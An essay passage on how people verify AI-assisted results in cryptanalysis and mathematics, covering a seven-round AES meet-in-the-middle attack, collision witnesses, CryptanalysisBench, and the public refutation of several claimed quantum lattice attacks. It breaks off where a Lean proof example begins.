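Outsiders can check a running attack as easily as the HAWK one only if its finders release the code or use it to recover keys that outsiders generate. Anthropic announced the LEA attack before publishing the full results, so at that point outsiders had to trust its claim that it had recovered keys.

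### Collisions anyone can check

A hash function turns a message into a short fingerprint. Two different messages with the same fingerprint are called a collision. A collision is an ideal witness because a checker only has to compute two fingerprints and compare them. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, November 2026) reports 13 results on hash functions built from AES or from Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 standard. Language models did the mathematics and wrote the code. The models cost less than $1,000 to use, not counting the computing needed to run the attacks. The results come with 25 witnesses, each of which takes less than a tenth of a second to check.

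One of them solves a public challenge that had been open for 15 years. It consists of two 638-bit messages that have the same 160-bit fingerprint under six rounds of a smaller version of Keccak. Finding such a pair by trying messages at random would take about 2⁸⁰ attempts, far more than academics have the computing power to make, so the pair shows that a shortcut exists. The pair doesn't show how much computation the shortcut takes. Liu and colleagues put that at about 2⁴⁹, and a doubter would have to run the code or read the analysis to confirm it.

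They chose this method because models often made subtle mistakes in long written attacks, such as miscounting how many variables were still free. They first fix the target and the available computing, then have the models find an attack that can run with that computing on a weakened version of the target. If the attack produces a witness, people have good reason to trust the mathematics behind it before extending it to stronger versions.

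A witness proves only the specific claim it was checked against. Each round of Keccak mixes in a fixed constant, and two of the 13 results use constants outside the range that the official challenges allow. Liu and colleagues label these two separately, but a reader who saw only a program print "OK" could easily miss the difference.

The McEliece keys that Saarinen recovered also need careful interpretation. The number in each challenge's label measures the work of a naive search, but the work his method needs depends on other features of the key. His method took about six minutes on a laptop to solve TII-252, but four and a half hours on a server with 28 virtual processors to solve TII-129. He says the method works against specific kinds of parameters, so the recovered keys are not evidence that the standardised version of McEliece is weak.

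### AI grinding

In August 2026 Olejnik and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki used models to look for flaws in published cryptography papers. In their workflow, which they call "AI grinding", the models generate as many hypotheses as they can, the researchers trust none of them, and most fail when tested. Olejnik describes three of the breaks that survived testing and mentions several others.

The simplest example is in a commitment scheme, which lets someone commit to a message now and open it later, but should prevent them from changing it in between. The rule for checking an opening contains a multiplier that the scheme allows to be zero. If it is zero, the equation becomes 0 = 0 and the same commitment opens to any message. A reader can confirm this by substituting zero into the rule.

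Another attack breaks a scheme for computing on encrypted data. The public key consists of equations about the secret key, with random noise added so that nobody can solve them. For one family of the kinds of noise that the paper allows, the scheme's encoding removes the noise, usually leaving exact equations that an attacker can solve for the secret key. A journal published the paper in August, and Olejnik found the failure on the day he started examining it.

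The third break takes a little more checking. It concerns an electronic voting protocol in which voters must be able to make fake receipts to satisfy a coercer. Olejnik and Naskręcki found that the fakes differ statistically from genuine receipts, so a coercer could tell them apart. To confirm this, a checker needs more than one receipt and has to run the same test on genuine receipts as a control, because a test that flagged everything as fake would seem to work if it were run only on fakes.

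Checks like these let people work outside their own field. Olejnik has no doctorate in cryptography or mathematics, but he and Naskręcki did not have to trust a model's explanation of why a scheme fails when they could break the scheme themselves. Olejnik still needed Naskręcki's knowledge of algebra to refine the results.

### A disproof with no single witness

In May 2026, the Dispatch newsletter *An AI Model Just Broke a 50-Year Math Conjecture* called OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in geometry a "genuine mathematical counterexample". That conjecture can't be disproved by an example like Alpöge's map, though the word "counterexample" suggests one.

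Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. More precisely, for every positive ε, the number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. If somebody found a million points with 16 million such pairs, which is about n^1.2, a computer could count the pairs, but this would not disprove the conjecture, because a million may not be large enough.

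Refuting the conjecture requires fixing one value of ε and giving a construction that exceeds n^(1+ε) for arbitrarily large sets of n points. A computer can check any one of these sets, but only a proof can cover them all, so OpenAI's result needed expert readers. The five mathematicians who posted a shorter proof on the day of the announcement must already have spent time on the result.

The claim that a determinant is always −2 also covers infinitely many cases, but a computer can check it just by comparing the coefficients of two polynomials. No similar calculation was available for the points in the plane.

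### Why the known successes are easy to check

A list of famous AI results gives a misleading picture of what models usually produce. Suppose a laboratory's models make 1,000 claims and 100 of them come with a witness. The laboratory can test those 100 in an afternoon and publish only the 20 that pass. Everything it publishes will be correct, whether 1% or 50% of the other 900 claims are true.

Liu and colleagues deliberately report only results that have a witness, and keep their theoretical claims about stronger versions in separate papers and files. This is a good way to avoid false claims, but their 13 correct results don't show how often the models' other arguments are correct. Olejnik likewise reports that most ideas failed but doesn't say how many there were.

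The models may also be better at problems of this kind. Saarinen says one reason for their recent progress is that mathematics suits training in which a program checks the model's answer and rewards it if it is right. If that is an important reason, models will tend to be more reliable where answers are easy to check, and their success with counterexamples and attacks that run will make people too confident about long written proofs.

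A benchmark avoids part of this problem by fixing the tasks in advance, so that failures count too. CryptanalysisBench, which academics and Anthropic released in July 2026, has 191 tasks. The Hacker News reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in its easier tier, and between six and 12 full-strength schemes in the harder one. These figures show how often models can find an attack, but not how often a model is right when it offers an attack that nobody can run.

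## Attacks too costly to run: the seven-round AES result

The attack on seven-round AES is the best-documented case in which checking a result took longer than finding it. Claude Mythos Preview came up with the main idea after about three days of almost unattended work and refined it over the next few days. Anthropic reports that in early runs the model kept concluding that AES was too well studied to attack, and a researcher had to tell it not to switch to another cipher. Two researchers then spent several hundred hours deciding whether to believe the result.

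### How the attack works

AES-128 works on 16 bytes at a time. In each round it replaces every byte using a fixed table, the S-box, then mixes the bytes and adds a round key, which it derives from the secret key. "Adding" means XOR. Each bit of the sum is 1 if the corresponding input bits differ and 0 if they match, so anything added to itself gives zero.

This is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker guesses a few bytes of the round keys at either end, just enough to undo the outermost rounds and expose the four in the middle. The attacker then takes 256 messages that differ in only one byte as they enter those four rounds, and records one particular byte of each output. This gives a list of 256 bytes. There are 2²⁰⁴⁸ such lists, but four rounds of AES can produce at most 2²⁰⁰ of them, whatever the key. Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its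 S-box* dates this discovery to 2008. In principle, the attacker can store all of these lists in a table beforehand. The recorded list will be in the table if the guess of the key bytes was right, and almost never otherwise.

A table with 2²⁰⁰ entries is useless against a key with only 2¹²⁸ possible values, so cryptographers looked for ways to shrink it. In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir did so by using only messages from pairs whose differences follow a rare pattern, which is why the attack needs so many messages. They also noticed that one key byte affects only the order of the list. If the table ignores order and records how often each value occurs, the attacker doesn't have to guess that byte. Three years later Derbez, Fouque and Jean brought the data, time and memory all below 2¹⁰⁰ in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*. Claude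 started from another version of their attack, which uses less memory but needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts. That version takes as much work as 2⁹⁹ encryptions.

That version still tries all 256 values of one more key byte. This byte is on the far side of an S-box, so it changes the values in the list and not just their order. Claude found a way to skip this guess too. The AES S-box treats a byte as an element of a number system with 256 elements, takes its reciprocal, and then applies a fixed scrambling that involves no key. The argument takes four steps:

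1. For each message, the attacker can compute S(a) + k, where S is the S-box, a is the byte that the table is about and k is the unknown key byte. Adding the values for two messages cancels k. Undoing the fixed scrambling then leaves 1/a + 1/a′.
2. The table holds no values of a, only differences d = a + a′. Let s be the value of a for one reference message. For any other message, the sum in step 1 is 1/s + 1/(s + d), which equals d/(s(s + d)).
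3. The reciprocal of that, g, is s²/d + s. So the attacker's numbers are the table's numbers, 1/d, all multiplied by the same s² and shifted by the same s.
4. The ratio (g₁ + g₂)/(g₁ + g₃) therefore equals (1/d₁ + 1/d₂)/(1/d₁ + 1/d₃), because s cancels in each sum and s² cancels in the ratio. The attacker can compute it without knowing k or s.

Claude called this a Möbius bridge. The fingerprint the attacker actually looks up in the table must combine all 255 values of g in a way that doesn't depend on their order, but it eliminates s on the same principle.

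### What a checker has to confirm

The algebra is easy to check by hand. Checking whether it speeds up the attack is harder, because computing the fingerprint also takes work. Nasr and Carlini measure work in table lookups and count 160 lookups as one encryption (ten rounds of 16 S-boxes).

| Version | Passes through the main loop | Lookups per pass | Total, in encryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 attack | 2⁹⁶ | 1,280 | 2⁹⁹ |
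| Möbius bridge, fingerprint computed the obvious way | 2⁸⁸ | about 524,000 | 2^99.7 |
| With a faster way to compute the fingerprint | 2⁸⁸ | 1,690 | 2^91.4 |
| With all the optimisations | 2⁸⁸ | 388 | 2^89.3 |

The attack in the second row is slower than the one it was meant to improve, so the whole gain, a factor of between 2^7.6 and 2^9.7 (about 200 to 800), depends on the bookkeeping in the last two rows. If the analysis left out a factor of 2^8, the true totals would be 2^99.4, which is worse than the 2013 attack, and 2^97.3, which is only about three times better.

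Such a factor could be overlooked in the choice of reference message. The fingerprint depends on which of the 256 messages serves as the reference, and the attacker doesn't know which one the table used. Nasr and Carlini argue that the only entry that can match already has the right reference. Without that argument, the attacker could try all 256 messages in turn, but Nasr and Carlini note that this would exactly undo the saving.

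Slips of this size are easy to make. An appendix to the paper lists 2⁸⁰ table entries for the 2013 attack, but the main text lists 2⁸⁸ for the same amount of data. This slip is harmless because building the table is a small part of the attack's computation. Correcting it raises the estimated total from 2^106.50 processor cycles to about 2^106.55.

A checker also has to confirm how much memory the attack needs and how likely it is to succeed. The derivation above fails when a byte is zero, because zero has no reciprocal, so the attack stores a second fingerprint for each list. That doubles the table to 2⁸⁹ entries of about 26 bytes each, or roughly 2⁹⁰ blocks of 16 bytes, which is about what the 2013 attack needed. The chance of success is also unchanged at about 63%, because 2¹⁰⁵ messages contain one suitable pair on average and sometimes contain none. The attack needs as much data as before,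 and data is still by far the largest of its three requirements, ahead of time and memory. In a different version that balances the three, the largest falls from 2⁹⁹ to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5.

Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), thought it unclear how real the speedup was, since an analysis on paper might not hold up once somebody worked out every detail. Nasr and Carlini's timings partly resolve this. They measured how many processor cycles one table entry and one guess take in each attack, and multiplied by the number of entries and guesses. The new attack takes as long as 2^90.4 encryptions in ordinary software, or 2^95.5 encryptions using a processor's special AES instructions, which are much faster. The 2013 attack takes as long as about 2^104 of these faster encryptions, so the measured speedup is about 360 times, even though 2^95.5 is far above the advertised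 2^89.3. The speedup falls to about 115 times if Claude's other optimisations are also applied to the old attack.

### The partial checks

The algebra guarantees that the right guess will match the table if the special cases are handled correctly, but wrong guesses may match too. If too many do, the attacker loses the time that the bridge saved.

Nasr and Carlini's Lean proof about false matches shows that if a list is completely random, the chance that its fingerprint is among N stored ones is at most N × 2⁻²⁰⁰. But the theorem doesn't cover storing only the first 13 bytes of each fingerprint, as the attack does, and nobody has proved that wrong guesses give random lists. Nasr and Carlini say that their estimate of false matches rests on experiments, not on this theorem. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), an otherwise careful walk-through, describes the Lean theorem as a check of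 the bridge identity, but the formal statement in the paper is only about false matches.

The experiments used three billion random lists at a time, which is enough to test about the first seven bytes of a fingerprint. The paper extrapolates to the remaining bytes. This matters because an earlier fingerprint that Claude designed had a similar flaw. In the version for the awkward zero cases, it lost about three bits of randomness over its first six bytes, and the seventh byte was almost determined by the others. The researchers estimated that it had about 85 bits in total, but the attack needed 91, which is one reason the final attack uses a different fingerprint. By the paper's figures, a similar loss in the untested bytes of the new fingerprint would raise the attack's total work from 2^89.3 to about 2^91 and reduce the speedup from about 800 times to a little over 200.

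For one random key, the researchers also tried all 2³² values of four bytes of the last round key. Only the correct value matched the expected 13-byte fingerprint, and no wrong value matched more than five of its bytes. This is strong evidence about one key and one table entry, but the real table has 2⁸⁹ entries.

The researchers could run the complete attack only on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key. It recovered all eight keys in one experiment and all 50 in another. Trying all 17 million possible keys would have been much faster, since building the attack's table took 77 minutes on 32 processor cores. The miniature cipher uses six-bit units instead of bytes, so the bridge should reduce lookups by a factor of 2⁶, or 64, and it did. Recovering a key was only 18 to 20 times faster than with the old attack, because each fingerprint takes longer to compute. The experiments are good evidence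 that the parts of the attack work together, but the costs could still behave differently at full size.

The attack recovered all 50 keys in a test on real seven-round AES-128, but the researchers used their knowledge of each key to pick a suitable pair of messages and to construct the one table entry that should match, which they mixed with about 17 million decoys. The test therefore shows that the remaining steps lead to the key once an attacker has the right pair and the right entry. It didn't measure how many false matches the full table would produce. It also didn't check whether 2¹⁰⁵ messages will contain a suitable pair, but the new attack takes that part unchanged from the 2013 attack.

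Nasr and Carlini designed these experiments and had a language model carry them out, so the checks are not fully independent of the kind of system being checked. However, the code is public, and Dunkelman, Keller, Shamir, Derbez and Jean all commented on a draft. They are five of the six people who developed the 2010 and 2013 attacks, so they are among the most likely to notice a mistake, though commenting on the draft doesn't mean they endorsed it. An overlooked factor of 2⁸ now seems unlikely, but a factor of two or four is quite possible and would matter little.

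### Time, hours and money

Whether checking cost more than finding depends on the unit.

| Unit | Finding the attack | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | About a week | Nearly a month |
| Researchers' hours | Building the system and writing a few prompts (no published total) | Several hundred |
| Money | About $100,000 of model use | $45,000, if it took 300 hours at $150 an hour |

The 300 hours and the $150 hourly rate are illustrative, though two people working full-time for four weeks would put in 320 hours. At 300 hours, checking would cost more than finding only if the rate were above $333 an hour. The researchers' hours include learning the field and writing the paper, so checking alone took less time. But the table leaves out the computing for the experiments and the time of the specialists who read the draft.

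If the price of using the model fell by more than half, checking would also cost more money than using the model. If a search found one attack like this every week, and each took two people four weeks to check, eight people would have to work full-time to keep up.

Specialists would probably have been much faster, since somebody who already knew the 2013 attack could go straight to the new parts. If that took 40 hours, checking would cost $6,000 and take no longer than finding the result did. Nobody has published how long the specialists spent on the draft, and they started with a paper that already contained months of other people's work and a set of finished experiments. But even a specialist couldn't run the attack, so they would still have to go through the operation counts and the special cases. There are also few such specialists, and Anthropic had already called on several of them.

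Nasr and Carlini think they could have produced the paper ten times faster if a program could have checked the attack without running it. Cryptographers would first have to formalise their attack techniques to make such a check possible. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) agrees that the field needs this formalisation and complains that too many papers invent their own notation for what is fundamentally the same thing.

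### When an attack rests on assumptions

Even a perfect reading of the AES paper would leave some heuristic assumptions unproven, though human cryptographers had relied on most of them before. It is most useful to ask what would happen if each were false. For example, if suitable pairs of messages were half as common as the analysis assumes, the chance of success would fall from 63% to 39%. The 2013 attack would be weakened in the same way, so Claude's attack would still be an improvement over it.

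The balanced version of the attack assumes that each byte of a stored fingerprint matches a wrong guess only as often as it would by chance. Using a longer fingerprint removes the need for this assumption but raises the attack's complexity from 2^96.3 to 2^96.9, an increase of about half. The attack still assumes that wrong guesses produce lists that look random.

In other attacks the whole claim depends on the assumptions. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes the June attack, which would recover HAWK's secret key in polynomial time (the kind of efficiency that defines P) if four assumptions from number theory hold. Doubling the key size would have been enough against Claude's attack but might not help much against this one. The algorithm randomly disguises the public key again and again until it gets a version that is easier to solve. Saarinen's experiments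 suggested that, as keys grow, such versions become rare too quickly for the attack to run in polynomial time. A referee could therefore find no mistake in the deduction and still be wrong to conclude that HAWK was broken.

Written arguments by human cryptographers often contain errors too. Aumasson asked language models to look for bugs in the security proofs of papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading cryptography conference, and reports that the models found problems in most of them, though the results may still be true. Aumasson also expects models to find errors in the estimated costs of attacks.

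### What an automatic test can score

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) avoids these difficulties by counting only attacks that run, so nobody has to read an argument. The model writes an attack program, while a separate program holds the secret key and answers only the queries that the rules permit. The grader then runs the attack again with fresh secrets. In some tasks the attack only has to tell two cases apart, which random guessing would do half the time, so it has to win at least 17 of 20 games. Random guessing would pass that test about once in 800 tries.

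The benchmark therefore can't reward an attack that is too slow to run. It lists seven-round AES among its hardest targets, but a model that cut the attack time from 2^99 to 2^89.3 would score nothing, because its program would never finish. A model also scores nothing if it finds the right weakness but runs out of time before it has working code, which Fluri and colleagues say is a common failure.

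The benchmark partly makes up for this by including weakened versions of schemes that nobody can break in practice. But weakening a scheme can introduce new flaws unrelated to its design, and each model had eight or nine wins that exploited such flaws. People had to read the models' work to identify these wins. The same was true at full strength, where the five models between them broke 14 schemes that had no known practical attack or only a very slow one. The grader confirmed all 14 wins, but ten exploited bugs in the sample code, two exploited gaps in the specification, and only two exploited flaws in the designs themselves.

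One of those two was in KINDI, a scheme for agreeing on secret keys. Its designers had left out a standard safeguard to save time and had published a proof that they didn't need it. Claude Mythos 5 recovered the secret key anyway. The proof relied on a false lemma, an error that apparently nobody had reported before.

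## False claims and the work of refuting them

Apparently nobody noticed the false lemma behind KINDI until a model broke the scheme. Claims to have broken lattice cryptography as a whole get much more attention, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on it. Several of these claims have been publicly refuted since 2024, and there is a fairly good record of who checked them and how long it took. Most have no known connection with AI, so they provide a baseline for judging false results from models.

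### Chen's nine steps

*Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) claimed that a quantum computer could efficiently solve learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from many linear equations that each contain a small error. The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on a version of this problem being hard. Chen's method needed smaller errors than those schemes use, so it didn't break them, but an improved method might have.

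The algorithm runs a nine-step quantum procedure about n times, where n is the dimension of the problem. Each run should produce one exact equation about the secret, and ordinary algebra then solves the equations. The paper appeared on 10 April 2024. A week later, in *That IACR preprint*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2024) reported that none of the specialists he had asked was ready to give a verdict, and that he couldn't get even a rough intuition for why the algorithm should work. A chat server for people reading the paper gained 400 members in two days. One early reader, Omri Shmueli, reported a bug, but Chen replied that it was not a problem.

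On 18 April Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found another bug, this time in step 9, which was supposed to produce the equation. That step wrongly treated a quantum state as repeating with a certain period. The same day, Chen thanked them, wrote that he didn't know how to fix the bug and withdrew the claim. The Quantum Insider reprinted his note in *Scientists Spot Mistake in Proposed PQC-Cracking Algorithm*.

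Eight days was a long time for a claim of this kind to survive. Moore and Young (2022), in *A Quantum Polynomial-Time Solution to The Dihedral Hidden Subgroup Problem*, claimed to solve a related problem and withdrew the paper after four days. One of Aaronson's commenters recalls that a 2016 claim by Lior Eldar and Peter Shor seemed plausible for only about a day before Oded Regev pointed out the mistake.

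All of these claims had to be refuted by people reading the papers, because nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run the algorithms. In *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, Schneier (2024) recommended being suspicious of such speed claims until somebody can code and test the algorithms. The people who made the claims conceded quickly, which spared everyone else from reading further.

### Attacks that need the secret or ignore it

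The next attempt, Zhang's *Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms*, tried to repair Chen's with a "provably correct" replacement for step 9. The cryptographer Daniel Apon posted a rebuttal, *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing* (Apon, 2025), on 18 October 2025 and a final revision ten days later. Zhang changed the algorithm between versions, so Apon had to check both. Apon argues that the first version can compute the answer only if it is already known, and that the later one rests on a misunderstanding of basic quantum mechanics.

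Neither Zhang's abstract nor Apon's mentions a language model, so there is no evidence from either side that a model wrote any of it.

In May 2026 Ming-Xing Luo completed a four-part series claiming that a quantum computer with about 1,400 error-corrected qubits could break ML-KEM, HAWK and several other schemes. In *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026), the security consultant Marin Ivezic, who reviewed the series with the cryptographer Jasmine Sandler, describes a flaw that invalidates the attack on ML-KEM. The attack works on an object computed from the public key, but two keys with the same public matrix and different secrets produce the same object, so nothing extracted from it can reveal which secret was used.

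Apon confirmed this within eight days after the last part appeared. Thomas Espitau, another cryptographer, added that the attack produces a single element where it needs a vector of several, and that Luo cites a paper Espitau co-wrote for a result that isn't in it.

Some of the other errors take only minutes to check. The series treats √2 as a unit, meaning a number whose reciprocal belongs to the same number system, but 1/√2 does not belong to the system Luo uses. The series also specifies 64 registers of 46,080 bits at one stage of the algorithm, which is about 2.9 million qubits, or 2,100 times the advertised total.

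An invented citation is a typical mistake for a language model, but people also misread papers, and Luo had not published on lattices before. No source shows that a model wrote the series.

An attack has to work without access to the secret, and its output has to depend on the secret. A reader can test both requirements without following the whole derivation. These two attacks each failed one of the tests, while Chen's algorithm and the next one passed both.

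### The dihedral coset problem

In August 2026 Daniel Simon, a researcher at Amazon Web Services, claimed to have solved a quantum computing problem that had been open for more than 20 years. People took the claim seriously because in 1994 he had published one of the first quantum algorithms with an exponential advantage. That work led to Shor's algorithm for factoring, which would break much of today's public-key cryptography.

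The dihedral coset problem is to find a hidden number d between 0 and N − 1, where N is about 2ⁿ. The computer receives samples, each a quantum combination of the pairs (0, x) and (1, x + d). The addition wraps around at N, and x is different in every sample. Measuring a sample immediately gives only one of the pairs, which is effectively random and carries no information about d. The algorithm therefore has to combine many samples before measuring them fully.

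The name "dihedral" comes from the symmetries of a regular polygon. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, explains that quantum computers are good at finding hidden shifts among a polygon's rotations, which is how Shor's algorithm works. Adding flips gives the dihedral group and seems to remove that advantage. The number of steps in the best known algorithm, by Greg Kuperberg, grows roughly as 2^√n.

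Lattice cryptography depends on the dihedral problem because Regev showed how to turn certain lattice problems into it, so anyone who could solve it efficiently could also solve those lattice problems efficiently. Later work connected the dihedral problem to learning with errors and, in 2026, to the version of learning with errors used in ML-KEM. Peikert thought Simon's claim, if correct, would break more or less all lattice cryptography. The draft had no attack on any particular key size, but he considered the exact figures unimportant because people would improve the approach if it worked at all.

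Regev had also found most of an algorithm for the dihedral problem:

1. A Fourier transform and a measurement turn each sample into a quantum bit, b, and an ordinary number, y, which serves as its label.
2. The computer adds up the labels of the bits that equal 1, again wrapping around at N. It measures all of this sum except the top bit, h.
3. This leaves a combination of h = 0 and h = 1, whose sums differ by N/2. The difference gives the two parts the same sign if d is even and opposite signs if d is odd, so reading the signs would reveal the last bit of d.
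4. Before it can read them, the computer must erase the bits b, which are still tied to h and hide the signs.

The fourth step is the obstacle, because erasing the bits seems to require finding which labels add up to a given total, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

In a 2024 comment on Aaronson's post about Chen, Simon described the fourth step as a matter of cleaning up some garbage at the end. Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, proposed a new way to do this step. The algorithm divides the bits into small groups, then transforms and measures each group. A group that gives all zeros leaves no stray signs and goes into set A. The other groups go into set B and do leave stray signs, but Simon argued that the algorithm can ignore these because they affect both halves of the combination equally.

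There is no evidence that a model produced this idea. Simon had been thinking about the fourth step for at least two years. He thanks five people in his acknowledgements, including Vidick, who had found the bug in Chen's paper, and does not mention AI there.

### The gaps in the lemmas

Simon's algorithm would have been impossible to test even on a tiny example. Bernstein (2026), in *Relaxing constraints in Simon's algorithm*, notes that it seems to need more than n¹³ qubits. For n = 2, that is more than 8,192, far too many to simulate. He suggests a version that needs only about n^1.5 log n samples and might be testable, but offers no evidence on whether the algorithm works.

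Simon's claim therefore depended on four lemmas, and the draft, which appeared on 6 August, gave only sketches of the proofs of three of them. Ivezic's *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) is a running account of the checking. Ivezic says he is not a theoretical cryptographer, but he quotes the people who did the work, including Apon, Bernstein, the quantum algorithms researcher Sam Jaques and Elena Kirshanova, a co-author of one of the papers that the claim relied on. Simon also joined the discussion. By 9 August the checkers had found gaps in Lemmas 3 and 4.

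Lemma 3 is about the sign that a string b of the original bits receives from D, the string that the computer later measures. The sign is positive if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is even, and negative if it is odd. If D were uniformly random, two different strings would usually be equally likely to get the same sign or opposite signs. Simon's proof relied on this kind of independence. But the measurement makes some values of D more likely than others, and the algorithm uses D itself to choose set A.

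Apon wrote a one-page counterexample to the independence that Simon needed. D is zero at every position in set A, so two strings that differ only at those positions always get the same sign. For example, if the first position is in A, then D starts with 0, and 101 and 001 get the same sign whatever the rest of D is.

Simon acknowledged that his first draft had confused the uniform distribution with the actual one, and he rewrote the proof. He posted a revision on 11 August, and Apon answered it with the counterexample that night.

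Lemma 4 has a different flaw. The algorithm works only if the ratio of two alternatives' amplitudes is close to 1. The proof replaces a sum of positive and negative terms with a count, which can't be negative, so it would give a ratio near 1 even if the true ratio were −1. In that case the algorithm would return the wrong bit every time, and repeating it would only increase people's confidence in the wrong answer.

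Kirshanova reported that an AI-assisted analysis had "potentially found a bug in Lemma 4", which agreed with another analysis circulating among the checkers. The model helped by pointing to a suspect place, which specialists could then examine. There is no similar evidence about how much the other refuters used AI, and Bernstein marked his paper "No LLM usage".

Guo and Yang (2026), two physicists at Tsinghua University, tried to make the lemmas rigorous in *Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm*. They fully proved revised forms of the three sketched lemmas. They replaced Lemma 4's claim about a ratio with a claim about a difference, and showed that this was enough for the final argument. One gap remained, because the proofs assume that set A is chosen independently of D, but Simon's algorithm chooses A by looking at D.

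### A proof that the algorithm fails

The gaps in the proof did not settle whether the algorithm worked. On 13 August Peikert said that calling the proof flawed was not enough, and predicted that something more decisive would follow soon.

The refutation took two days. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that the algorithm itself can't work, however anyone analyses it. Simon's draft had thanked Seyoon Ragavan for his help and cited a personal communication from him.

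They argue that after the first sum, Simon's algorithm uses the labels only to compute the top few bits of each group's sum, which the labels' low-order bits almost never affect. The same happens in decimal arithmetic. Suppose someone adds 40 random thirty-digit numbers, drops any overflow and wants only the first two digits of the result. Keeping just the first ten digits of each number gives the wrong answer at most about once in 2.5 million tries, because the discarded parts add up to less than 40 units in the tenth digit.

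Similarly, the top third of each label is enough to imitate Simon's algorithm almost perfectly. Gupte and colleagues prove that an algorithm of this type that uses so little of the labels can guess the last bit of d only slightly better than a coin toss, with an advantage of at most 2^(−n/3) times a polynomial factor. If n is 300 and we ignore that factor, the advantage is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and detecting a bias that small takes about 2²⁰⁰ runs.

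After this, even a better proof of Lemma 3 or Lemma 4 could not make the algorithm work. The theorem doesn't rule out every efficient algorithm for the dihedral problem, but it suggests that one built on Regev's plan would have to use the labels much more when erasing the bits.

Gupte and colleagues also released Lean code for their results. Bernstein described it the same day as a computer-checked proof that the ratio of the algorithm's cost to its success probability is at least 2^(n/9), which grows exponentially with n. A reader who relies on the Lean proof no longer has to choose between Simon's informal argument and someone else's, but still has to confirm that the proof's formal statement describes Simon's algorithm.

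Unlike Chen, Simon did not withdraw his claim. In August he wrote that he was evaluating the refutation. On 7 October he added a note responding to it, and the next day he posted a revised paper. According to Ivezic, Gupte and colleagues had not withdrawn their result by 11 October. Their theorem covers a broad class of algorithms, so it may also apply to a revised algorithm, but someone has to check whether it does.

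### When the falsehood came from a model

Steve Hsu announced that *Physics Letters B* had published his physics paper, which he said was based on original work by GPT-5. The journal's referees had passed the paper, and the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim realised only after a while that it didn't support its claims. He uses it as the example in his essay on science slop.

Oppenheim objected to the paper's criteria, not its equations. Such a refutation can be harder to settle because no one can point to a single wrong line. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the paper nonsense in *Theoretical Physics Slop*. One commenter thought the word too harsh, and another replied that it was accurate for a paper whose tests don't match its claims.

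One reader also complained in the comments that Hsu had explained GPT-5's part in the research in a separate paper, while the published article's acknowledgements mentioned only peripheral uses of AI. Someone who read only the article would not have known that its central idea came from a model. If other authors disclose less than Hsu did, published cases of AI error will be undercounted.

The other documented example comes from mathematics. Three October manuscripts looked good enough for OpenAI to release under its name, but it withdrew them over a sign error. An error like this is clearer than the one in the physics paper because once a reader has found the wrong sign, others can check it quickly, though they still have to work out whether the theorem holds.

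### How much work refutation takes

The table lists the lattice claims and the physics paper, along with the people who found or confirmed the errors or worked on the proof in public. Many others read the papers without leaving a record.

| Claim | Evidence that AI was involved | Time until refutation | People named | Kind of refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, 2024 | None | 8 days | Wu and Vidick | A bug in one essential step |
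| Zhang, 2025 | None | Not recorded; Apon revised his note over 10 days | Apon | Circular reasoning, then errors in quantum mechanics |
| Luo, 2026 | None | 8 days from the final part | Ivezic, Sandler, Apon and Espitau | The attack's output doesn't depend on the secret |
| Simon, 2026 | None for the claim; a model helped to check it | 9 days from publication | Nine, not counting Simon | Gaps in the lemmas, then a proof that the algorithm fails |
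| Hsu, *Physics Letters B* | Hsu's own announcement | Found after publication | Oppenheim | The criteria don't address the stated problem |

None of the accounts of these refutations gives the number of hours spent. If the nine people who worked on Simon's paper spent 20 hours each, the total would be 180 hours. If one in ten of the server's 400 members spent five hours on Chen's paper, the total would be 200 hours. These totals are guesses, but they are of the same order of magnitude as the several hundred hours that two researchers spent learning about and checking the seven-round AES attack, which turned out to be correct.

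Scientific American reports that paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-generated solutions to research problems, whereas reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. The mathematician Lauren Williams called the grading a "painful, thankless task". Much of that half-year is presumably waiting time, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast experts can deliver a verdict than of how many hours they save.

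Volunteers checked the lattice claims because much depended on them and, in Simon's case, because of who had made the claim. A human author's reputation also gives readers some reason to expect care. Kevin Buzzard, quoted by Fortune (2026), observes that language models fill gaps with plausible-sounding material and, unlike a human colleague, have no reputation at stake if they are wrong. A reader deciding whether to spend a week on a model's proof therefore lacks that reason to expect care, unless the person submitting it has staked their own reputation on it.

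Most false claims never get this kind of scrutiny. Aaronson contrasted Chen's serious effort with the supposed proofs about P and NP that he receives every day. Nobody counts the false claims that experts ignore, so the publicly refuted ones can't show how many there are, what share came from models, or how long an average one would take to refute. Suppose experts publicly refute five claims out of 1,000, each in about a week. The other 995 might contain blunders that take ten minutes to find, or errors that would take months. Some of the claims that nobody read may also be correct.

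## Machine-checked proofs: what the computer certifies, what people must still read, and what formalising costs

A Lean file compiles if Lean processes it to the end without reporting an error. A file can compile without containing a real machine-checked proof, so readers need to be able to tell the difference before relying on code such as Gupte and colleagues'.

### What Lean does

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

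```
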